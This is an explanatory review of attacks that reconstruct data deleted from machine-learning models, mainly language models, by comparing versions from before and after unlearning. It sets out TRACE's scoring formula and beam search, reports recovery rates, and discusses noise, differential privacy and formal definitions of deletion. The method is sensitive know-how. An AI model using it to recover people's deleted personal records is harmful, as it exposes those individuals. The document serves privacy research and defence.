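The attacker first compares the two models' embedding tables, which have one row for each token, and keeps the tokens whose rows differ. When an owner unlearns a text by gradient ascent, the gradient is zero for the row of any token that isn't in the text, so that row doesn't change. If the owner removed only the sentence "Alice is allergic to penicillin", and each word were one token, the attacker would be left with five tokens and 120 possible orders. In practice, an owner may remove many texts at once, and tokens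 can repeat, so there are far too many combinations to try.

Some models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, so unlearning changes every row. For one such model, Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers kept the 6,000 tokens whose rows changed most. Many of these tokens were unrelated to the deleted texts, but the attack still recovered about two thirds of the texts on TOFU.

The attacker builds texts from the remaining tokens with a beam search. At each step, it ranks the candidates by

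(PPL_new − PPL_old) / PPL_old^A,

where PPL_old and PPL_new are a candidate's perplexities in the stale and updated models. The top of the fraction rewards text whose perplexity rose after unlearning. The bottom penalises text that the stale model already found surprising, and the exponent A sets how heavy that penalty is. The table shows why both parts matter, using invented perplexities and an exponent of 3.

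| Candidate | Stale perplexity | Updated perplexity | Rise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 4 | 20 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Retained sentence | 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Jumbled words | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.0009 |

The combined score ranks the deleted sentence first. An attacker who used only the lowest perplexity in the model before deletion would choose the retained sentence, and one who used only the largest rise in perplexity after deletion would choose the jumbled words.

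The exponent grows with the length of the candidate, according to A = α + β log n, where n is the number of tokens. With the usual settings of α = 2 and β = 0.5, it is about 3 for seven tokens and 3.7 for thirty. The penalty starts low because even a memorised text can have high perplexity after one or two words, which are too few to identify it. Perplexity falls as the text continues, so a heavy penalty at the start would eliminate the right beginnings. The attack also ranks the candidates a second time with α = 6 and keeps the best from both lists. The second ranking favours fluent text whose perplexity rose only slightly, which the first could miss.

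When an owner has deleted several texts, a single search tends to fill up with variations on the easiest one. The attack avoids this by searching in two stages:

1. It starts from tokens that could begin a sentence, such as those with a capital letter, and keeps a large number of candidates at each step. It groups candidates that share most of their words, and stops when the number of groups falls to a target that the attacker has set.
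2. It completes the saved beginnings with a narrower search. Whenever it finishes a text, it removes the beginnings that the text already covers, then continues with the others until none are left.

For eight deleted texts, the researchers set the target at 12 groups. An attacker might not know how many texts the owner deleted, but this seems to matter little. In a test on MUSE, targets from 8 to 14 all gave rates of complete recovery between 92.5% and 95%.

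In the main experiments, the owner unlearned eight randomly chosen samples at a time, and the researchers averaged the results over ten such batches. The table shows complete recoveries after gradient ascent. A dash means the paper reports no result for that combination.

| Model | TOFU, full attack | TOFU, stale perplexity only | MUSE, full attack | MUSE, stale perplexity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
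| TinyLlama-1.1B | 78.75% | 10% | 80% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.5% | 0% | – | – |
| StableLM-3B | – | – | 80% | 46.25% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95% | 28.75% | 93.75% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 47.5% | 93.75% | 31.25% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 93.75% | 33.75% | 92.5% | 35% |

The results were similar for five other approximate methods. Across all six, the attack fully recovered between 61% and 96% of the deleted samples, depending on the model, dataset and method. The researchers stopped each unlearning run where the perplexity of the deleted and retained texts was closest to that of a retrained model, so the attack doesn't depend on unlearning far more than necessary.

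The comparison columns give results for a search that ranks candidates only by their perplexity in the stale model, but it still uses the list of changed tokens, which requires both models. An attacker with only the stale model would not have that list and would probably recover less, so the table probably understates how much comparing the models helps. Results for four other unlearning methods support this. These methods also train on retained texts, which adds tokens from those texts to the list. With these methods, the search by stale perplexity recovered only 7.5% of the TOFU samples from LLaMA2-7B instead of 28.75%, while the full attack still recovered at least 90%.

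*TRACE* also reports better results than the method of Wu and colleagues. On biomedical texts of 512 tokens, its attack recovered more than twice as much from LLaMA2-7B, even though only the older method received the first ten words. It also did better on shorter texts about public figures, where both attacks received the same first words. However, these comparisons favour the newer attack because it could read the models' parameters and compare many candidates at each step, while the older one uses only probabilities and writes a single continuation. The model's owner also used approximate unlearning, and Wu and colleagues had found that their method gains less from such updates than from full retraining.

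### Memorised text and false reconstructions

The high recovery rates come from models that had many chances to memorise the deleted texts. In *TRACE*, each model trained for five epochs on a small dataset, such as the 4,000 questions and answers in TOFU or about 6,300 news sentences from MUSE. More epochs made the texts easier to recover. Wu and colleagues consider two or three epochs realistic for a well-tuned model and used that many in most of their tests. Their recovery rates were much lower.

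The tests resemble the situation of a hospital or company that fine-tunes a public model on its own records and later has to delete some of them. They provide much less evidence about documents in the *pretraining* data, the text that a language model learns from first. Developers typically use trillions of tokens of this text, and a model may see a given document only once. None of these studies removed a document from the pretraining data of a large language model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained models from scratch, but only small ones. Without a known beginning, their search found some phrases that contained rare words or appeared dozens of times, but it missed all four of the real sentences they tested with different beginnings. Those sentences appeared between two and six times.

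The recovery rates in *TRACE* also don't count false reconstructions. For each deleted text, the researchers take the closest match from everything the attack produced, so an attack that returned eight correct texts and eight invented ones would still score 100%. False texts are likely, because the search aims for up to 12 different beginnings when the owner has deleted only eight texts.

The paper's examples include some of these errors. When the owner deleted 32 news sentences at once, the attack reproduced most of them word for word, including one about a teenager who pleaded guilty to murder. Another deleted sentence reported that a politician had been "not concerned" about her party's finances. The attack recovered it correctly, but also produced a longer version in which she added that the party was "in the black" at the end of 2019. The longer version is as fluent as the correct one,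 but it makes a claim about a real person that the deleted sentence didn't contain.

The researchers could identify the correct version because they had the deleted texts. An attacker would have only the scores, and the false sentence also scored well enough to be included in the results. To measure how much an attacker could learn, a study would also have to report what share of the reconstructed texts are correct. A convincing false version could also harm a person whose record was deleted, especially if others believe it came from the original data.

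## When does the comparison work, and when does it fail?

The comparison works best when the deleted record caused most of the difference between the two models, as it does after an approximate update that removes only a few records. It tends to fail when other differences outweigh the record's effect, such as those caused by random choices in a full retraining of a neural network. An attacker who already knows part of the record can sometimes succeed where one who knows nothing about it would fail.

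### Signal and noise

The *signal* is the part of the difference between the two models that comes from removing the record. The *noise* is the rest of that difference, including the effects of random choices in training, other people's records and rounding.

The club's totals contained no noise, so subtracting one from the other gave Alice's exact gift of 70. If the treasurer adds carelessly and each total is typically off by 10, the two errors combine to about 14 (10 × √2), so the subtraction gives 70, plus or minus 14. If each total were typically off by 100, the combined error would be about 141, and the result would reveal almost nothing about Alice's gift. But a mistake that affects both totals equally, such as counting Bob's gift twice each time, cancels out. Likewise, random choices in training hide a record only to the extent that they differ between the two versions of the model.

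An attack can also tolerate less noise when there are more possible answers. Suppose an attacker gives every candidate a score, the deleted record scores 3 points higher than the others on average, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. With one wrong candidate, the attacker picks the right one 98% of the time. With 10,000 wrong candidates, this falls to about 21%, because one of them often outscores the deleted record by chance. Knowing how a text begins rules out most of the wrong candidates, so it can help as much as a stronger signal.

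### How much two training runs differ by chance

The random choices in training depend on a number called the *seed*. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared the effect of changing the seed with the effect of swapping one training record. They trained thousands of logistic regressions and small neural networks on four datasets. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than swapping a record.

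For a logistic regression that distinguishes planes from birds, the largest distance between the weights before and after swapping one record was 0.057. The reported spread across seeds implies that the weights from two runs on the same data are typically about 0.84 apart, which is 15 times as far. For a neural network trained on the same images, the corresponding distances are 4.8 and about 14.

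These distances make the network look safer than it is. The distance of 14 adds up the variation in 521 weights, each of which varies by only about 0.44. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the noise in the difference between two networks is about 0.6 in any one direction. An attacker who knew which way a record pushes the weights could easily detect a push of 4.8. For the logistic regression, the same calculation gives a noise of about 0.12, which would still hide a push of 0.057. The direction of the push depends on the seed, so the attacker could know it only roughly. Still, the need to know the direction is another reason why it is easier to check a known record than to find an unknown one.

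Seeds also change what models predict. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), pairs of networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5% of predictions. Varying one random factor, such as the order of the data, produced as much variation as varying the data order, starting parameters and random image alterations together. An owner who fixes only some of these factors therefore may not reduce the noise.

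Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of removing one image can be distinguished from this variation. They trained small networks on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR10 images, removed one image at a time, and measured the change in loss on test images. For each comparison they calculated a p-value, which is low when chance is unlikely to explain the change. If removing an image had no effect, the p-values would average about 0.5.

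| Training images | Random starting parameters | Random data order only |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that a typical CIFAR10 training image's effect on the model's output for other images was indistinguishable from noise. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) likewise found that the measured influence of a training example changes greatly with the random seed. However, an attacker who has the deleted image can measure its effect on the model's output for that same image, which is usually much larger.

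Even when both versions are trained with the same seed, noise remains a problem for the owner and the attacker. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical networks with no randomness and made a very small change to one copy in each pair. Early in training, changing a single weight made the two copies settle on clearly different solutions. The same change later in training had no such effect. Deleting a record also slightly changes an early training step, so retraining from a random start can amplify that change into differences that have little to do with the record's content.

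Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks trained from scratch. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parameters should therefore differ much less by chance, which makes the deleted data easier to detect. But stability varied between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

### Retraining and approximate updates

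Bertran and colleagues' attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions, despite full retraining. It worked this well because retraining these models adds no random noise. Ridge regression has a single best set of weights, which a formula gives directly, so retraining on the same data always produces the same weights.

A single best solution helps the attacker only if training reaches it. Hyland and Tople's logistic regressions also had a single best solution, but each training step used a small random batch, and the researchers stopped once the model performed well enough. The weights ended up near the best solution, at a point that depended on the seed. Bertran and colleagues trained both models until they converged, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a logistic regression trained like Hyland and Tople's.

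For language models, *TRACE* compared retraining with *negative preference optimisation* (NPO). NPO is an approximate method that lowers the probability of the deleted text while limiting how much the model changes from the original. The researchers trained TinyLlama on news sentences for four epochs and deleted eight sentences at a time.

| Update and access | Deleted sentences recovered in full |
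|---|---|
| NPO, with parameters | 51.25% |
| NPO, with probabilities only | 27.5% |
| Retraining | 5% |

An approximate update starts from the stale model, so all the randomness of the original training cancels out. It also leaves most of the embedding table unchanged, so the attacker has only a short list of tokens to search. Retraining also changes the entries for tokens in the retained texts, which makes the list much less useful. The attack that uses only probabilities doesn't have this list, but it still recovered 27.5% of sentences after NPO. Losing the list probably explains about half of the drop from 51.25% to 5%, and noise in the token probabilities may explain the rest. The 5% is a rough figure, since it would be only four sentences if this test used ten batches of eight, like the main experiments.

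The attack that continues a passage from its beginning gave the opposite result. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on this attack, tested it on Phi-1.5 with TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. Adding a retrained model to the stale one raised full recoveries from 7% to 12%, while adding a model from any of six approximate methods raised them to only 7.3–9%.

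This seems to be because the approximate updates damaged the model. Wu and colleagues removed a tenth of the data at once, and five of the six methods roughly halved the model's score on the retained answers. The difference between the two models then reflected this general damage as well as the deleted text. The sixth method also trained on retained answers, which preserved most of the score, and the attacker's 9% came from this method. In *TRACE*, the owner usually removed only eight texts and avoided unlearning more than necessary, so less damage obscured the signal. Wu and colleagues also set w to 1.2 instead of 2 for the approximate methods, which may account for some of the gap.

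Their attack can work after retraining because the attacker knows how the passage begins. At each step, the attacker only has to choose among the few tokens to which the stale model assigns high probability, while the attacker in *TRACE* must search a huge number of candidates for the whole text. Both studies retrained by fine-tuning a pretrained model again, so the two versions had much in common. Neither tested repeating the pretraining from a random start, which should add far more noise.

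### Deleting several records at once

Each additional deletion adds another signal to the difference between the two models. Extra deletions therefore add noise for someone trying to recover a particular person's record, but they also provide more targets for someone who would accept anyone's record.

In *TRACE*, the share of texts recovered in full from LLaMA2-7B after gradient ascent fell slowly as the batch grew.

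| Texts deleted together | TOFU | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 93.75% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 32 | 88.75% | 87.81% |
| 128 | 71.09% | 74.22% |

Each text was somewhat safer in a larger batch, but the attacker recovered far more texts in total, about 91 from a batch of 128 TOFU texts compared with 7 or 8 from a batch of 8. The recovery rate fell partly because the attacker's search was limited. When 32 news sentences were deleted with NPO, keeping three times as many candidates at each step raised the rate of full recovery from 86.56% to 92.81%. An attacker with enough computing power can therefore offset some of the protection of a large batch.

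Wu and colleagues found that the number of deleted texts made little difference to their attack on Phi-1.5. They suggest this is because models memorise each text separately. The known beginning probably matters too, because it directs both models to one particular text, and the other deleted texts have little effect on what comes next. Attacks on images have no equivalent of this beginning, which is one reason Hu and colleagues had trouble separating images deleted together.

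For deletion inference, Chen and colleagues tested group deletions on the New York check-in data. Their attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 when the owner deleted one record to 0.842 when the owner deleted ten of the 5,000 records (0.2%), which is still far better than guessing.

### Versions the attacker never saw

An attacker who checks a model only occasionally may miss several updates. The difference between the two versions they compare then combines all the deletions made in between, just as the change in the club's totals would combine Alice's and Bob's gifts if both had left.

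Chen and colleagues tested the attack with up to 250 unseen versions of the model between the two being compared, each with one more record removed. The attack weakened as the number of unseen versions grew, although its AUC against logistic regression stayed at 0.84 or above with fewer than ten. This matches the result for group deletions, as expected, because deleting ten records one by one leaves the same final dataset as deleting them together.

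They argue that deletions are too rare to hide a record in practice. Their example is Google Search, which received about 3.2 million requests to remove links in five years, less than 0.2% of the links it indexes. But the number of deletions may matter more than their share of the data. In a linear model, ten deletions hide Alice among nine other people whether the owner has 5,000 records or 5 million, because a larger dataset reduces everyone's effect on the model by about the same factor. Google's requests averaged about 1,750 a day, so a model with that many deletions would combine many people's deletions in each update, even if it were updated daily. If a small hospital got only one request a year, there would be no other deletions to hide that record.

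New records can also hide a deletion, but Chen and colleagues found only a slight effect. The AUC was 0.940 when the owner deleted ten records and added ten others. Oddly, this is higher than the 0.842 for ten deletions alone, although adding records should increase the noise. These results are therefore better evidence that other changes weaken the attack than of how much they do.

### Memorisation and access

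Removing a record changes a model more if the model has memorised that record. In *TRACE*, training TinyLlama for longer on the news sentences made them much easier to recover after unlearning with NPO, whether the comparison used the model's parameters or only its token probabilities.

| Training epochs | Full recovery with parameters | Full recovery with probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.25% | 27.5% |
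| 5 | 76.25% | 55% |
| 6 | 83.75% | 57.5% |

Going from four epochs to five added about 25 percentage points in both cases, while running the unlearning for longer made little difference. This suggests that how well the stale model learned the text matters most.

Wu and colleagues found that comparing the two models helped less as training went on. This doesn't contradict *TRACE*, because Wu's team measured how much the comparison adds to what the pre-deletion model reveals alone. A model trained for longer repeats more of its training text on its own, so comparing it with the updated model adds less.

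In the earlier example, the stale model gave "penicillin" a probability of 0.4, the updated model gave it 0.1, and the comparison changed the answer from "nuts" to "penicillin". If longer training had raised the stale probability to 0.7, the stale model would have answered "penicillin" without the comparison. If the stale model had barely learned the record and gave "penicillin" only 0.12, the comparison with w = 2 would raise this to only about 0.14, and the attacker would still answer "nuts". The comparison therefore helps most with records that the model has partly memorised. For the person whose record was deleted, however, the total an attacker can recover matters more than how much the comparison adds, and more memorisation increases that total.

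Without the parameters, the attacker has to consider the whole vocabulary at every step, and some wrong beginnings score better than the right ones by chance. *TRACE* predicts that this will be a bigger obstacle for models with larger vocabularies. Still, an attacker who could see only probabilities recovered more than half of the sentences after five epochs, so hiding the parameters doesn't prevent recovery from a model that has memorised its data.

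### Compressing the updated model

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, which changes its parameters in ways unrelated to the deletion. *TRACE* used NPO to remove news sentences from LLaMA2-7B, then tested two forms of compression on the updated model.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits. Reducing the model to 4 bits per parameter left full recovery at 95%. Much milder rounding defeated one version of Quan and Montana's attack, which depends on tiny differences between large totals. *TRACE* looks for texts whose perplexity rose sharply, and a little rounding hardly changes that rise.

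*Pruning* sets a fraction of the parameters to zero. The table shows the average share of a deleted sentence's words that the attack recovered in the right order, and the updated model's perplexity on the deleted sentences.

| Parameters removed | Words recovered | Perplexity of deleted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 16.07 |
| 10% | 95% | 17.50 |
| 30% | 85% | 13.58 |
| 50% | 64% | 5.07 |

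Removing half of the parameters made the attack less effective, but it also created another privacy problem by undoing much of the unlearning. The updated model became far better at predicting the deleted sentences. This made it more similar to the stale model, which weakened the signal.

### What the tests cover

None of these tests used a frontier-scale model, or two versions of a model that a company had deployed. The largest language model was Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model with about 47 billion parameters. Most of the tests of individual conditions used models with 1 to 7 billion. It isn't clear how the results would change at a larger scale. In *TRACE*, the models with at least 7 billion parameters generally revealed more than the smaller ones, probably because they memorise more. But a frontier model has fewer chances to memorise any one document from its pretraining data, and retraining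 it from scratch would add a lot of noise.

| Condition | Effect on recovery | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model trained to its exact optimum | Almost perfect, even after retraining | Strong: a formula, confirmed on real data |
| New random seed for a neural network | Harder | Strong that seeds add noise in small networks; indirect for the attacks themselves |
| Retraining instead of an approximate update | Much harder without a known beginning; can help an attacker who has one | Moderate: one small model in each study, with different unlearning settings |
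| More records deleted together | Usually harder for each record, but more records recovered in total | Moderate: several kinds of model, but little effect for Wu and colleagues |
| Unseen versions in between | Harder | Limited: mainly one dataset in Chen and colleagues |
| More memorisation | Easier, though the second model eventually adds less | Fairly strong: two text attacks agree, on models of up to 7 billion parameters |
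| Probabilities instead of parameters | Harder, but often still possible | Limited for text: one small model in *TRACE* |
| 4-bit quantisation | Almost no effect | Limited: one model and one dataset |
| Removing half of the parameters | Harder, but reverses much of the unlearning | Limited: one model and one dataset |

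## Does retraining without a record protect the person who asked for deletion?

Retraining without a record protects the person who asked for deletion from someone who sees only the new model, as long as the remaining records reveal little about her. It doesn't protect her from someone who can compare the new model with the old one. Random noise in training can limit what the comparison reveals, but the guarantee depends on noise in the old model, which the owner trained before she requested deletion. Her request can also expose people who never asked for deletion.

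### What the retraining standard requires

Exact unlearning requires the updated model to have the same probability distribution as a model trained with the same algorithm on the dataset without the deleted record.

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, write the approximate version with two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set O of possible models,

P[updated model is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[retrained model is in O] + δ,

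and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A δ above 0 allows rare exceptions. Setting both numbers to 0 gives exact unlearning.

Both versions of the standard constrain only the updated model, not what someone could learn by comparing it with the original. In an example by Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, a training algorithm ignores the data and outputs a random string of bits, such as 0110. When someone asks the owner to delete the record 1011, the owner flips the output wherever the record has a 1, which gives 1101. Flipping some bits of a random string produces another random string, so the updated output has exactly the distribution that retraining would give. Neither string alone reveals anything about the record, but someone with both can see that they differ in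 the first, third and fourth places and so recover 1011.

Nobody would build a model this way, and real retraining would draw a new random string that revealed nothing. But retraining done properly can also expose the deleted record, as happened when the club recalculated its total without Alice's gift.

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) points out that imitating retraining protects privacy only if the retained records contain little information about the deleted ones. If Alice deletes her genetic record but her identical twin's record stays in the training data, a model retrained without Alice's record may still reveal much of what her record contained.

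### Could the attacker have used the stale model anyway?

A serious objection to blaming unlearning for this is that whoever holds the old model had access to Alice's data before she asked for deletion and could have attacked that model at any time. Unlearning removed her record from the new model, which is all it was meant to do.

Several researchers take a similar view. Chourasia and Shah exclude before-and-after comparisons from their analysis because they rely on information published before the deletion request. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that complying with a deletion request is separate from privacy. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, accept that an attacker might learn a whole record before its deletion and publish it afterwards.

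The objection would be decisive if the stale model alone revealed as much as the pair. To check whether it does, we can split the information in the pair into two parts:

I(x; stale, updated) = I(x; stale) + I(x; updated | stale).

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. I(x; stale) is what someone with the stale model could learn about x without the updated one, and I(x; updated | stale) is what the updated model adds for that person. Retraining keeps a different quantity low, I(x; updated). In the bit-string example, if all 16 possible records are equally likely, I(x; stale) and I(x; updated) are both 0, while I(x; updated | stale) is 4 bits, the entire record.

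Gao and colleagues found a similar effect with real text, using *n-gram models*, simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it. Such a model stores only how often short word sequences occur across the whole dataset, which here was about 42,000 sentences. The attacker asks for the probability of every possible sequence before and after one sentence is deleted, and keeps the sequences whose probability fell. If these are "Alice is", "is allergic", "allergic to" and "to penicillin", they fit together only as "Alice is allergic to penicillin".

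In 1,000 trials with full retraining, the attack recovered the exact sentence 62% of the time from models that use word pairs and 97.3% from models that use triples. Triples probably work better because neighbouring triples share two words, so there are fewer ways to join them. The stale model alone contains all the same sequences but does not show which ones came from Alice's sentence.

The objection fails for models like these and for the linear models on which single-model attacks did hardly better than guessing. The deletion gave the attacker the missing information. Someone in Alice's position would have been safer from anyone holding the pre-deletion model if she had never asked for deletion.

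The objection holds where the model from before the deletion already reveals the record. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Llama2-7B on news articles, for example, also having the updated model helped the attacker only a little. Most of that leak came from the original training, and no unlearning method could have removed it from a saved copy of the earlier model.

### What differential privacy guarantees

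*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect what a training algorithm produces. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private, or ε-private for short, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in the content of one record, and any set O of possible models,

P[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) is in O].

Differential privacy resembles the approximate retraining standard, but it compares two ordinary training runs on slightly different data. Model owners usually achieve it by adding random noise during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Many practical methods also allow a small δ, which the calculations below leave out.

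Suppose the owner trained the stale model with an ε-private algorithm, then trained the updated model afresh on the retained records, R, with new random choices. An attacker sees both models and wants to know whether the deleted record was x or x′. The two training runs are separate, so the probability of seeing a particular stale model s and updated model u is a product:

P[s and u, if the record was x] = P[A(R with x) = s] × P[A(R) = u].

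The second factor doesn't involve the deleted record, so it is the same for x′. It cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

P[s and u, if x] / P[s and u, if x′] = P[A(R with x) = s] / P[A(R with x′) = s] ≤ e^ε.

The two models together are therefore as private as the stale model alone. An attacker who already knows R learns nothing more about the deleted record's content from the updated model, and the bound covers even that attacker.

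For example, suppose the attacker is 1% sure that Alice's record says she has a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 99. Seeing the models can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. The odds become at most about 2.7 to 99, so the attacker ends up at most about 2.7% sure.

The proof applies only when the model is retrained from scratch without the record. In the bit-string example, the first output ignores the data, so it is perfectly private (ε = 0). The two outputs together still reveal everything, because the owner used the record to compute the second one. Many approximate updates also use the deleted record's gradient, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

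The noise also has to be in the stale model. If the club published an exact first total and added noise only to the second, subtracting one from the other would give an outsider only an estimate of Alice's gift, but anyone who knew what the other members gave could still work it out from the first total.

People who stay in the data get a weaker guarantee, because both models depend on their records. If both training runs are ε-private, each model can multiply the odds about Bob's record by up to e^ε, so the pair can multiply them by up to e^(2ε). With ε equal to 1, a 1% suspicion about Bob could rise to at most about 6.9%. This limit grows with every new version that includes him.

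Hiding which record the owner deleted depends on the updated model. In Gao and colleagues' deletion inference game, the stale model was trained on both candidate records, so it doesn't help the attacker tell which one was deleted. The updated model was trained on only one of them. If that training was ε-differentially private, the attacker's odds of guessing correctly rise from even to at most e^ε to 1. With ε equal to 1, the attacker could still win up to 73% of games. With ε equal to 0.1, the limit is about 52.5%. This is why Gao and colleagues say that differential privacy prevents all of their attacks only with strong privacy settings.

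The guarantee weakens for people with several records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the standard bound for k records as kε. If ten of the deleted records belonged to Alice, an ε of 1 would become 10, and a 1% suspicion could rise to 99.6%. Some definitions of ε compare datasets with and without a record, while others compare datasets with different versions of it. Under the first kind, changing a record's content counts as one removal and one addition, so the ε in the calculations above would have to be doubled.

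When privacy is defined by comparing datasets with and without a record, a private model already meets the approximate retraining standard for one deletion. The owner can leave the model unchanged, so there is no second version to compare it with.

### What other definitions of deletion forbid

The strictest of several proposed alternatives to the retraining standard is *deletion-compliance*, which Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan defined in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). The definition compares the real world, in which Alice gives the owner her data and later deletes it, with an imaginary one in which she never contacts the owner. What the owner has stored and what everyone else has seen must look almost the same in both. Even a gap in memory where her file used to be could violate this standard, since it might reveal the file's size.

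This rules out comparing two models whenever the comparison would reveal Alice's record. But it also means the owner can't reveal her data to anyone even before she asks for deletion, because the owner couldn't take it back. The club couldn't publish exact totals, and a public bulletin board would be impossible.

Gao and colleagues relax this definition so that if Alice contributes two records and deletes one, nobody else should be able to tell which. Others may learn that a deletion happened, and the definition covers only what they see, not what the owner has stored. It still forbids publishing exact totals, because if Alice had given 70 and 20, a drop in the total from 500 to 430 would show that she had deleted the larger gift.

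Godin and Lamontagne, by contrast, require only that whatever the owner still stores after the deletion could be worked out from what other people have seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that this can be far too weak. It would let a bulletin board that tracks who has read each post keep a deleted post forever once one other person had read it.

Their own proposal, *deletion-as-control*, allows any use of Alice's data before deletion but not after. It compares the real world with one in which Alice never takes part but everyone else sends the owner the same messages as before. After the deletion, the owner's stored state must have a plausible explanation in that second world. If Bob reposted Alice's post under his own name, the owner may keep Bob's copy but must delete hers. The club's new total of 430 is also allowed, since it depends only on the other members' gifts.

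Deletion-as-control also lets an owner ignore deletion requests if they trained the model with differential privacy and then erased the dataset. The owner could keep using the model, with no loss of accuracy, even if every person in the data asked to leave. The retraining standard would eventually require a model no better than one trained on nothing. People who want their data out of a company's products might reasonably prefer the retraining standard in this case, even though the differentially private model reveals less about each of them.

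### Leaks from models released after the deletion

Chourasia and Shah show that the retraining standard can fail even against someone who never saw the stale model. This can happen when the stale model influences who else asks for deletion. In their example, the model is just the sum of the records. The data is either {−2, −1, 2}, with a sum of −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with a sum of 1. After the owner publishes the sum, everyone whose number has the same sign as the sum asks for deletion. The sum of the remaining records is therefore 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An outsider who knows how people react, but saw only the new sum, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

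Something similar could happen if a published model revealed that it had been trained on data from a member of a small community, and many others in that community then asked to have their data deleted. Their absence from the next model would suggest that the first person's data had been used. Chourasia and Shah prove that an attacker who can design how deletion requests depend on earlier models can identify a deleted record with near certainty from a single later model. That assumption is demanding, but the result shows that deleting a record doesn't remove the effects it has already had on other people's choices.

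Information can also leak through partial calculations, which some unlearning methods have the owner store so that later deletions take less computation. These may still contain traces of a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah prove that each new model can stay within the approximate standard while the whole series eventually makes it possible to identify the record.

For example, suppose each release includes one bit that proper retraining would set by a fair coin flip. A leftover calculation biases the bit, making it 1 with probability 52.5% if Alice's record contained a yes and 47.5% if it contained a no. Each release is within an ε of about 0.05 of retraining, and an observer learns almost nothing from one bit. But after 1,000 releases, an observer who guessed Alice's answer from the more common value would be right about 94% of the time.

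Their own definition therefore bans hidden stored data. It also requires each updated model to look like the output of some process, not necessarily retraining, that had no access to the deleted record or any request influenced by it. They prove that an owner can meet this definition only by also protecting the records still in the data, since otherwise people could react to what the models reveal about those records.

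The definition applies to each updated model separately, so it doesn't rule out recovering deleted data by comparing the models before and after deletion. The bit-string trick satisfies it because each string is random on its own. The table compares the definitions using the club's totals.

| Definition | What it restricts | Does it hide Alice's gift from someone who sees both totals? | Does it allow exact totals? |
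|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining standard | The updated model | No | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | The owner's stored data and everything others see | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Everything others see | Yes | No |
| Godin and Lamontagne | The owner's stored data | No | Yes |
| Cohen, Smith and colleagues | The owner's stored data | No | Yes |
| Chourasia and Shah | Each updated model separately | Not in general | No |

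Anyone who sees the exact totals before and after Alice's gift is deleted can subtract one from the other to find how much she gave. Any definition under which her gift stays hidden must therefore rule out exact totals, so an owner who wants to protect her has to publish something less precise.

### How one person's deletion can expose another

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues consider the people who stay. Suppose five members gave the club 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the club publishes the median, 30. Alice, who gave 50, leaves. With an even number of gifts, the club publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is now 20. That is another member's exact gift, and it became public because Alice left.

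The same thing can happen in *k-means clustering*, a common method that sorts data into groups and publishes each group's average, or centre. For example, the points 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 16 might be sorted into the groups {1, 2, 6} and {8, 9, 16}, with centres at 3 and 11. If the attacker owns the point 16 and deletes it, the right-hand centre moves to 8.5. The point 6 is now closer to that centre than to the left-hand one, so it changes groups, and the left-hand centre moves from 3 to 1.5. An attacker who knows the group sizes can calculate the point that moved as 3 × 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 6. In simulations, the researchers could often work out the group sizes from the centres too, and the attack exposed several points in a single run.

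Even the first median revealed a member's exact gift, so one could object that the median was never private. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore look for a task that is safe to perform once but becomes unsafe when people can delete their data. They adapt one from earlier work on differential privacy and call it *CountMod*.

Each record is a whole number from 1 to n. The algorithm counts the copies of each number in the data, then reports how many numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Changing one number's count changes the answer by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to make a single answer private.

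The secret data contains half of the numbers from 1 to n, once each. The attacker has added 3n copies of every number and can delete them at will. At the start, every count is a multiple of 3, or one more than that if the number is in the secret data. To find out how many numbers in some group are in the secret data, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Delete two copies of every number in the group.
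2. Read the new answer.
3. Delete one more copy of every number in the group, so that the attacker's own copies are again a multiple of 3.

The table shows the first two steps with n = 4, when the secret data is {1, 3} and the attacker asks about the group {1, 2}.

| Number | In the secret data? | Copies at the start | Copies after step 1 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 13 | 11 | 2 |
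| 2 | No | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 12 | 12 | 0 |

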